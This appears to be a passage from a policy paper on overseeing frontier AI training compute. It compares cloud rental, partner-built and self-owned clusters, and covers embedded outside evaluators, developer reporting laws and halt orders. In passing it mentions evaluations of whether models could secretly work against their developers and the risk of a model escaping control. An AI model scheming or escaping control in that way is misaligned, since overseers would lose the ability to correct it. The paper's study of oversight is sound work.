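In autumn 2026 Anthropic also began signing contracts for what it calls Anthropic Direct, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing hardware for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. Anthropic describes the scheme as a way to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Depending on how the contracts divide the work,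 Anthropic Direct may have no compute provider in the legal sense, in which case customer identification would put a duty on nobody at these sites. Outside staff will still run the buildings and could turn off the power, so they could enforce a halt order.

### Ordinary rental

xAI itself was an ordinary customer in 2024, when it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. Customer identification is meant for this kind of deal, and the provider could cut off one customer without closing the site.

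Resale can still hide the developer. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, received 72 per cent of its 2025 revenue from a single customer, almost certainly Microsoft. Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers. CoreWeave could identify Microsoft correctly and still not know whose model was on the chips, so an official would have to ask Microsoft as well.

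Large developers mix these arrangements. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, in addition to the $110 billion with Amazon. Anthropic also has its deals with SpaceX and CoreWeave and its own leases. Its filing describes all this compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the company has written software that assigns work to different chips at different providers. Adapting a large run to another type of chip takes effort, but Anthropic can choose where to start the next one, so whether an outside company has a duty to know about that run may depend on where Anthropic has free machines.

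### When the label decides

Suppose the US proposal of January 2024 has become law, and a partner builds a 160,000-chip cluster in Virginia for a French developer. The two companies could write their contract in three ways.

In a cloud service, the partner sells processing power on its own machines, and the developer installs whatever software it likes. Under the proposal, this is infrastructure as a service, so the partner has to identify the developer and report the run.

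In an **equipment lease**, a financing company buys the servers and leases them to the developer, which hires a contractor to run them. The financing company could argue that it supplies goods, as a company that leases lorries does, and the contractor could argue that it supplies only labour. If the financing company also housed and maintained the servers, its argument would be much weaker.

In a **leased building**, the developer buys the chips, and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling. Neither company provides processing to a customer, so the duty to identify customers doesn't apply.

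Real contracts vary in the same way. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is a cloud services agreement, even though Anthropic has the whole of Colossus 1. Anthropic's five-year contracts for TPUs are equipment leases. Companies probably chose these forms for financial and tax reasons. Changing the form is expensive because it alters who pays when chips fail and what lenders can seize, so few companies would do it just to avoid identity paperwork. But if the same definition also triggered a duty to shut down a run on request, companies would have good reason to dispute how their contracts are classified.

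One remedy is to look at use, as BIS does with its one-half test. By that test, Anthropic is the main user of Colossus 1 and New Carlisle, and OpenAI is the main user at Abilene, regardless of their contract terms. For Google, the test doesn't settle whether DeepMind is the main user, because its estimated share of the fleet ranges from 32 to 67 per cent. The answer could also differ between sites.

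A definition based on ownership can fail when a site's operator owns only part of it. Heim and colleagues direct their proposal at the legal entities that "own and operate data centers", and they deliberately include companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves. This works for Prometheus. But Meta will operate Hyperion while holding only a fifth of it, so a regulator who read "own and operate" strictly would find no company that did both.

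### How much compute has no outside customer

Ownership figures are a poor measure of the gap. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it to others, and Google and Meta use much of the rest for advertising and recommendations. It is better to start with the companies that train the largest models and find out whose chips they use.

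Epoch AI gives median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.64 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6.15 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their compute. DeepMind used Google's chips, Meta's laboratory used about 0.89 million of Meta's own, and SpaceXAI had 0.55 million at Colossus. Together, these three developers accounted for 3.02 million chips, so about half of the five developers' compute had no outside customer.

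The partner-built share comes from Epoch AI's list of large sites. At the end of 2025, four sites belonging to other companies each had a single developer listed as the user, and together they had 1.08 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had 470,000, another Amazon site for Anthropic had 210,000, Abilene had 250,000, and a Microsoft site for OpenAI had 150,000. Two sites that OpenAI shared with Microsoft could add up to 580,000 more. The rest of the total is ordinary rental.

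| Arrangement, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the five developers' compute |
|---|---|---|
| Self-owned (Meta, SpaceXAI) | 1.4 | 24% |
| In-house (Google DeepMind) | 1.6 | 26% |
| Partner-built (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 1.1 to 1.7 | 18 to 27% |
| Leased from a financing company | Not separable, probably small | Counted in the other rows |
| Ordinary rental | 1.5 to 2.0 | 24 to 33% |

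The estimate of one half is uncertain. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent of one another, the share without an outside customer is roughly 40 to 60 per cent. It could be as low as 33 per cent or as high as 69 per cent if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, at the edge of its 90 per cent range, but that is unlikely.

Two of the inputs are weak. Epoch AI had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their laboratories and other uses. Its figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. The figures also combine training with research and with answering users, so the share for training alone could differ.

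The selection of companies probably makes the estimate too low. It leaves out the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon, whose size Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls unknown. It also leaves out Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which uses its own large site at Zhangbei.

The share a rule would miss depends on its wording. A rule that covered every customer, whatever the arrangement was called, would miss the 40 to 60 per cent. A rule that let companies exempt partner-built clusters by calling them leases would miss about two-thirds to three-quarters.

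The newest list of sites gives a rough check. Its five largest, Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, have 4.85 million H100-equivalents in total. Colossus 2 and Prometheus, where the owner is also the main user, account for 46 per cent of that. Excluding the chips that Google appears to rent at Colossus 2 lowers the share to about 40 per cent, and excluding Anthropic's part would lower it further, but counting Microsoft's own use of Fairwater Atlanta would raise it. Google has no site among the five because it spreads its fleet over some twenty smaller ones, so a list of the largest sites understates in-house training.

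Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide at the end of 2025, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The 3 million without an outside customer were about a fifth to a quarter of that total.

The share without an outside customer has probably fallen since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have been quadrupling their compute each year, while the world's total has been tripling. If that continued through 2026 and the other three developers grew at the world's pace, the share would drop from a half to about 43 per cent, and SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google would lower it a little more. Anthropic Direct could reverse this. Anthropic expects the scheme to make up a growing part of its compute, and each cluster it moves there from Amazon or Google, where it is clearly a customer, will be held under leases that may not make it one.

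## What is lost when provider and developer are the same firm

A compute provider can do more for a government than identify customers. Heim and colleagues give it four roles: securing the machines and the models on them, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying what customers declare about their work, and enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off access. Reporting to the government is a separate duty that draws on the records. A company that trains on its own chips can do all of this, and some of it better than an outside provider could, but it would be supervising itself.

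### The four roles in one company

Security suffers least when a developer owns its cluster. An outside provider guards the building, runs firewalls and keeps customers apart, while the customer protects its own data and decides which of its staff may log in. Heim and colleagues expected this to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded, persistent ones. A developer that owns its machines does both jobs, and it has good reason to do them well, because a thief who copies the finished weights gets the product without paying for the training. However, a company will normally spend no more on security than a theft would cost it. If stolen weights helped someone attack a power grid, most of the damage would fall on other people. A government would have to set a higher standard by law, for outside providers as well.

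The records survive too, usually in more detail than an outside provider would have. An outside provider's count of chip-hours gives only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the training took, because development involves repeated attempts. For 160,000 H100s over ninety days, a provider would bill about 346 million chip-hours without knowing how many went into the finished model. A company that owns its cluster can find out by logging every job.

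A cloud provider and its customer have opposing financial interests in the usage records, so each has a reason to check them. The customer will dispute an inflated bill, and the provider loses money if it records too little. When a company trains on its own cluster, its usage records mostly help engineers schedule work. Nobody loses money if the records are wrong, and the company can delete them when it likes unless a law forbids it.

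Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor their own use and keep records in line with the customer scheme, though they leave the details to further research. Part of their list carries over easily: the purpose of each large project, its chip-hours, any departure from expected use, and each decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold. After an accident, investigators could use these to trace a model to its training run and the people who approved that run, if the company had kept the records honestly.

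Verification depends much more on who does it. Suppose the law requires developers to report any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the developer of our 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> run claims that it trained five separate models at the same time, each just under the limit. Each of those runs would use 32,000 chips, with little traffic between the groups, whereas a single run would keep all 160,000 chips exchanging results. An outside provider can see this traffic without reading the customer's code, so it could warn the government that the claim looked false. On a self-owned cluster, the network engineers can see the same pattern and may also be able to read the code and data, but they would have to contradict their own employer to warn anyone.

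An outside provider can enforce rules by refusing to start a large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or by closing the developer's account. It usually can't stop only one model, because it doesn't know what each job is. A developer that owns its cluster does know, so if it obeyed an order to halt, it could stop the training and leave the chips that answer users running. If it refused, officials would have no second company with control of the software. They could go to the courts, or to a landlord or power company, but cutting the power would also stop every other service on the site.

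### How separate a provider has to be

Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, and they warn that when the provider and developer are one firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress. Their examples are Google, which builds data centres for its own products, and the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. If partner-built clusters are included, the problem affects roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the five largest developers' compute.

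A cloud provider that is a close partner of the developer is still a better check than no separate provider. To hide a training run, two companies with separate staff, lawyers and accounts have to keep their stories consistent, even if they later have a contract dispute. The provider also risks a penalty over a model it doesn't own.

Ordinary providers also have reasons not to report. SpaceX and CoreWeave each earn so much from a single customer that neither would welcome a reason to cut that customer off. American banks generally depended less on any one client, and many still ignored their reporting duty for years. A provider's incentive to report truthfully therefore comes largely from the law, which has to make the penalty for silence larger than the loss of the customer. The law can also penalize a developer that owns its chips, but that developer weighs the penalty against the value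 of the model, which is much greater than a provider's margin on renting out the chips.

### A separate compliance unit

A company could at least separate the people who keep the cluster's records from the people who train on it. Google is well placed to do this because its cloud division already meters customers' use, whereas Meta would have to build such a unit from scratch. Google's cloud division could open an account for DeepMind, log its chip-hours, and refuse it compute above the threshold unless it provided the required documents.

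The unit would keep consistent records, signed by a named official, and a legislature could make it a crime to sign false ones. The unit would catch mistakes, and perhaps a research team that ignored the rules on its own. It would do little about a decision by top management to ignore them, because the unit and the laboratory answer to the same chief executive.

The largest American developers have promised something similar for the behaviour of their models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company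 will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team will make sure these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from both.

The board committee improves on a compliance unit alone because directors can overrule a chief executive, but this is less reassuring at a company like Meta, whose founder controls most of the votes.

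### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor could compare the company's compute records with evidence that the compliance unit doesn't produce, such as chip purchases, electricity bills and a count of the machines in the building. If the records showed 100,000 busy chips and the building held 160,000, the company would have to explain the other 60,000. The auditor would need the cluster's logs, the freedom to report what it finds, and an income that the company can't cut off.

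Outside reviewers of AI companies have mostly looked at models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such reviews as a source of evidence about models' capabilities and safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through the company's interface, with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

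In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies with access like an employee's. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

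Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the commentator thezvi quotes the agreements' main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data or model architecture |
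| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report | Narrow scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, with training and monitoring records for that run |
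| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers placed with OpenAI's own |

None of these terms mentions records of compute use. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to providing them, because its staff can use internal systems much as the company's risk assessment teams do, and some of those systems may show how much compute a run took. Without cluster logs, an outsider can estimate a run's compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, but Anthropic withholds the model architecture, which probably rules out such an estimate.

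At OpenAI, METR will study the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI has identified as its largest. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. A compute auditor would first check that a list of all the runs, with the chip-hours each one used, was complete. Transluce may not tell the public about results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. A government would most need an outside account of those models, because no customer or journalist can test them.

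The evaluators have some freedom to object. Anthropic can require narrow redactions from METR but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Apollo can say that a redaction has weakened its conclusions, but it may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi argues that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, since the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

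Financial ties and small evaluation teams are further weaknesses. Anthropic pays Faculty, the Accenture-owned company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies supply access and free use of their models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, when large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

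The pledge also came from the two developers that rented nearly all their compute at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train largely on chips they own, appear to have promised nothing beyond the accord, so the accord's auditor matters most for the ownership gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

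The auditor assesses whether the controls on models work as intended, so a company could pass the audit without showing anyone how it used its clusters that year. Still, the accord applies to models in training as well as to released ones, so a persistent auditor could ask for a complete list of training runs and compare it with the clusters' logs to check that the controls covered every run. This would add little work to the audit, and the standards due in January could require it. Even then, the auditor would report to the company's board, and the accord gives the government no power to act on the findings.

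### Protection for whistleblowers

An auditor who starts from the company's records may never find a run missing from them. Employees might know of it, because training on 160,000 chips requires a large staff to maintain the machines and prepare the data. Egan and Heim propose a cash reward for reporting violations, like the one for tips about money laundering, which Congress made more generous in 2022.

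Potential informants have reason to hesitate. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni has since written that former colleagues are afraid to speak. That fear could keep people quiet even if OpenAI's account is right.

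A law against retaliation would help only if the employee had a violation to report. If a company has no duty to declare its training runs, an engineer who reveals one discloses a trade secret without exposing an offence, so cluster owners would first have to be required to report their runs. Tips also arrive late. If one came on the sixtieth day of a ninety-day run, officials would have a month to confirm it and act, and a larger cluster might already have finished the same run.

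### Bank-style rules and competition law

Prudential rules exist to keep a bank sound and its judgement independent. US law, for example, limits how much a bank may lend to its affiliates and requires those loans to be on market terms, because a bank is a poor judge of a loan to its owner. Heim and colleagues think that compute providers may need prudential regulation in the longer term, with possible sanctions including the loss of an operating licence or of access to advanced chips.

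Under such a rule, DeepMind might be allowed to use Google's chips only under a written contract, after the same checks as any outside customer. An unrecorded job would be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the run exceeded a threshold. But the contract would be between two parts of one company, so its value would depend on inspectors visiting and reading the files. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against Google than against Meta or SpaceX, because Google designs most of its own.

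Competition law could go further and make the provider and the developer separate companies. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude, and compare these limits to restrictions in other industries on platform owners that do business on their own platforms. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. If a court split DeepMind from Google, DeepMind would become a customer under contract, which Google could identify and cut off.

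A court seems unlikely to separate provider from developer for the sake of supervision. Competition cases depend on whether competition was harmed, and a company can train on its own chips without harming any rival. Such cases also take years, during which a developer could finish several generations of models. Loosening partnerships between cloud companies and developers might also weaken supervision. A developer that could no longer sign a long exclusive contract with a cloud company would have one more reason to run its own cluster, as Anthropic already plans to do with leased hardware, and there it may have no provider.

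## Whether duties on developers already fill the gap

A government doesn't need a cloud company's records if it can make the developer report its own training runs. The European Union and California already impose duties on developers of large models, and New York will from January 2027. These duties apply whether the developer rents, leases or owns its chips, so one could argue that it hardly matters if there is no cloud customer to identify.

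### The case that the gap is small

Customer identification shows who is using a machine. The US Commerce Department proposed it in 2024 because it did not know which foreigners were using American servers. The public already knows, without such a rule, that Google trains Gemini and Meta trains Llama. Companies that own clusters of this size are among the richest in the world, and they announce their sites to investors, apply for building permits and release models under their own names.

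A duty on developers also avoids the disputes about contracts that weaken a duty on providers. California's SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. This definition applies whether the chips came through a cloud service or an equipment lease, and whether or not Google's cloud division has ever opened an account for DeepMind. If a developer split a run evenly among three cloud companies, each would see about a third of the compute, but the developer would know the total. SB 53 also requires the developer to count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

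The developer also knows what the model can do, which a provider usually can't find out. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours overseeing developers through licensed outside specialists, with the government stepping in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Compared with such oversight, requiring Meta to identify itself as its own customer would add very little.

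This argument seems right about identity, at least for the next year or two, but it is weaker for companies that aren't yet known as developers. Epoch AI estimates that companies other than the five largest developers had 6 to 10 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025, and 160,000 would have been about 2 per cent of that. Most of those chips were doing other work, but a list of well-known developers leaves out companies that could train a large model and haven't released one. The argument also assumes that officials learn about training runs through the laws on developers, and under most of those laws they don't.

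### The laws already adopted

The EU AI Act requires the earliest notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers normally know this before training begins because they allocate chips long in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also asks them to estimate the total before the main run. Developers must show in the notification that the model meets the threshold, which means giving a compute figure, but they need not disclose where the chips are.

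The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and the training time, and give it to the Commission on request. An official could use these two numbers in the training formula to estimate the size of the cluster, but not its location.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so a company that trains a model only for its own researchers can argue that it has nothing to notify. Losing European sales also wouldn't by itself stop a training run in Texas.

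The American state laws have a higher threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and require reports later. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report on a new model when releasing it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

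New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, as published by the New York State Senate, match California's almost word for word. The main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that large developers must register with a new state office. Illinois's legislature passed its own version, SB 315, around the beginning of June 2026, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The bill adds independent audits from 2028.

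California and New York both count a company as a frontier developer if it has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. Their laws therefore cover the company from the first day of the run, but it may not have to report on the model until the model's release, months later. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report such runs to the federal government until President Trump revoked it.

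### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its duties also start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and they grow with the developer's size.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None required | Report on each model at release, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
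| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish a risk framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report on the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months |

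A large developer could not develop a frontier model without a current registration statement. The statement contains only the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. It doesn't list training runs, data centres or chips, which an official would need to know about in a halt. The penalty for false information is $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over a ninety-day run. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would not have to register, because a company counts as a large developer only if it meets both the revenue and the spending conditions.

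The licensed verifiers are more promising. They would have access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and would send their reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time. Like an auditor under the White House accord, a verifier could check the company's list of training runs against the cluster's logs, but under the bill the government would see the result. However, a verifier's task is to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and the bill does not require it to look for runs missing from the list. Smaller developers would not have a verifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, so an engineer who knew about a hidden run would have no official channel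 for reporting it.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, for example. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding.

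An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. If the order were against Anthropic, Commerce could probably serve it on Amazon too, and Amazon would have to stop running the machines for the forbidden work. If Meta were training on its own cluster, Commerce might find a contractor or a landlord to serve, but there would be no cloud provider.

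Each order must name the developer and the model and describe what creates the risk, so officials must know about a run before they can suspend it. They could not use this power to stop every run above a certain size, because each order needs its own finding of imminent risk.

The bill's definition of a frontier model causes a further problem, because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and omits SB 53's words about intended compute. The 160,000-chip run passes that number on its nineteenth day, and until then the developer could argue that there is no frontier model to suspend. A run planned at 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would pass it with less than a tenth of the training left.

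Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or about $300 million a month. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, so a developer racing to build a valuable model might accept the fine. Wilful violations would be crimes, which would probably deter executives more.

### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, as part of a larger package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In late November he still hoped the House would pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The article describes provisions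 on a standards centre in the Commerce Department, which suggests he meant the larger package. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets lapse and must be reintroduced.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. It would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would probably also prevent a state from requiring developers to announce training runs. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI while people do little of the work, and to submit it to audits.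 These duties could let officials see work inside a company before a release, depending on when developers had to disclose it.

Several competing proposals focus on a model's release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a model before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would receive information about the training, but the training might already be over. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let Commerce ask a federal judge to block a dangerous model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act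 would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents.

### A ban in place of a report

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop the training runs themselves. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Heffernan (2026), an investment commentator who attacks the bill in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, reports that the pause would cover every system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more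 operations.

Under such a law, developers would have no runs of this size to report, and the agency would have to find hidden ones. The low threshold makes that harder. About 3,200 H100s can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation. Their servers would draw about 4 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, so the cluster would be far harder to detect than one with 160,000 H100s. Sanders and Casar's summary gives the agency the task of monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", but does not explain how it would find a developer that did not disclose a run. Sanders's separate Senate bill to freeze data-centre construction would stop new sites and upgrades, but would not by itself stop training in existing data centres.

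The pause has little chance of becoming law soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes.

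### A run that nobody announces

Suppose an American company owns 160,000 H100s in Texas and starts a ninety-day run on 1 February 2027. It tells nobody outside the company until it releases the model on 1 August.

The run passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its second day and 10<sup>26</sup> on 19 February. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it has broken the EU notification rule by mid-February at the latest. The Commission could fine the company later, but in February it has no reason to ask about the run, because it can't tell a missing notification from a run that never started.

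The company does not have to report anything to California or New York when the run begins. Training ends on 2 May, and its engineers may then start using the model. California might get its first hint of the model from the next quarterly summary, if the company thinks that internal use creates a catastrophic risk worth describing. On 1 August the company publishes its report on the model, as SB 53 requires. By then it has kept quiet for six months without breaking either state's rules on reporting a model. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have changed little, because the release report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and risk assessments, and does not have to give the compute, the dates of the run or the site.

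If the company had rented the chips, the American government would have known no more than it did, because it has never put into force a rule requiring cloud providers to report American customers. But a cloud provider would have known about the order for months, and officials could have asked it.

The table shows what each measure would give an official who wanted to know about such a run.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Notice around the start | Place | Amount of hardware | Check by someone else |
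|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | No | Can be estimated from documents on request | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | No | No | None required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | No | No | No | None required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Auditor |
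| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not passed, under revision | No | No | No | Auditor for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Run forbidden during the pause | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | New agency, by unstated means |

### On the day of a halt order

Suppose the FRONTIER Act's July text were in force when the company started its run, and the Secretary of Commerce wanted to stop all training of the most capable models on 15 March, the run's forty-third day. Each large developer's registration statement would give her officials a contact's name and telephone number. If the companies answered truthfully and wanted to obey, that might be enough. Developer duties would suit a pause the companies had agreed to. They would also make it easier to punish a company that lied, once the lie was discovered.

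If the company said it had no such run, officials could not easily check, because they would have no list of its sites or chips. The latest verifier's report could be almost six months old and might not mention a run that began in February. Officials could order a new assessment, but each day the verifier worked, the run would add about 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to the model, more than half the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold. They could not suspend the model under the bill without identifying it.

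An agreement between governments would also need evidence that does not come from the companies themselves. If the United States promised China that no American company was training above a limit, Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a letter from Meta to the Commerce Department as proof, even if the letter were accurate. The United States would want independent evidence too if China made the same promise.

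## Writing a cluster registration rule

On the forty-third day of the Texas run, the officials who wanted to stop it had a telephone number for each large developer but no list of clusters. A registration rule would provide that list by requiring companies to declare where their large clusters are, how big they are and who runs them, and to update the declaration when something changes. The duty would depend on having the hardware, so it would apply whether or not the company had an outside customer. The United States started to build such a register in 2023 and gave up in early 2025. Its drafts are the best starting point for a new rule, partly because a new drafter can learn from their mistakes.

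### The American attempt

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (*EO 14110*, Code of Federal Regulations). They had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a large cluster meant machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The clause covered clusters that companies kept for their own use as well as those they rented out.

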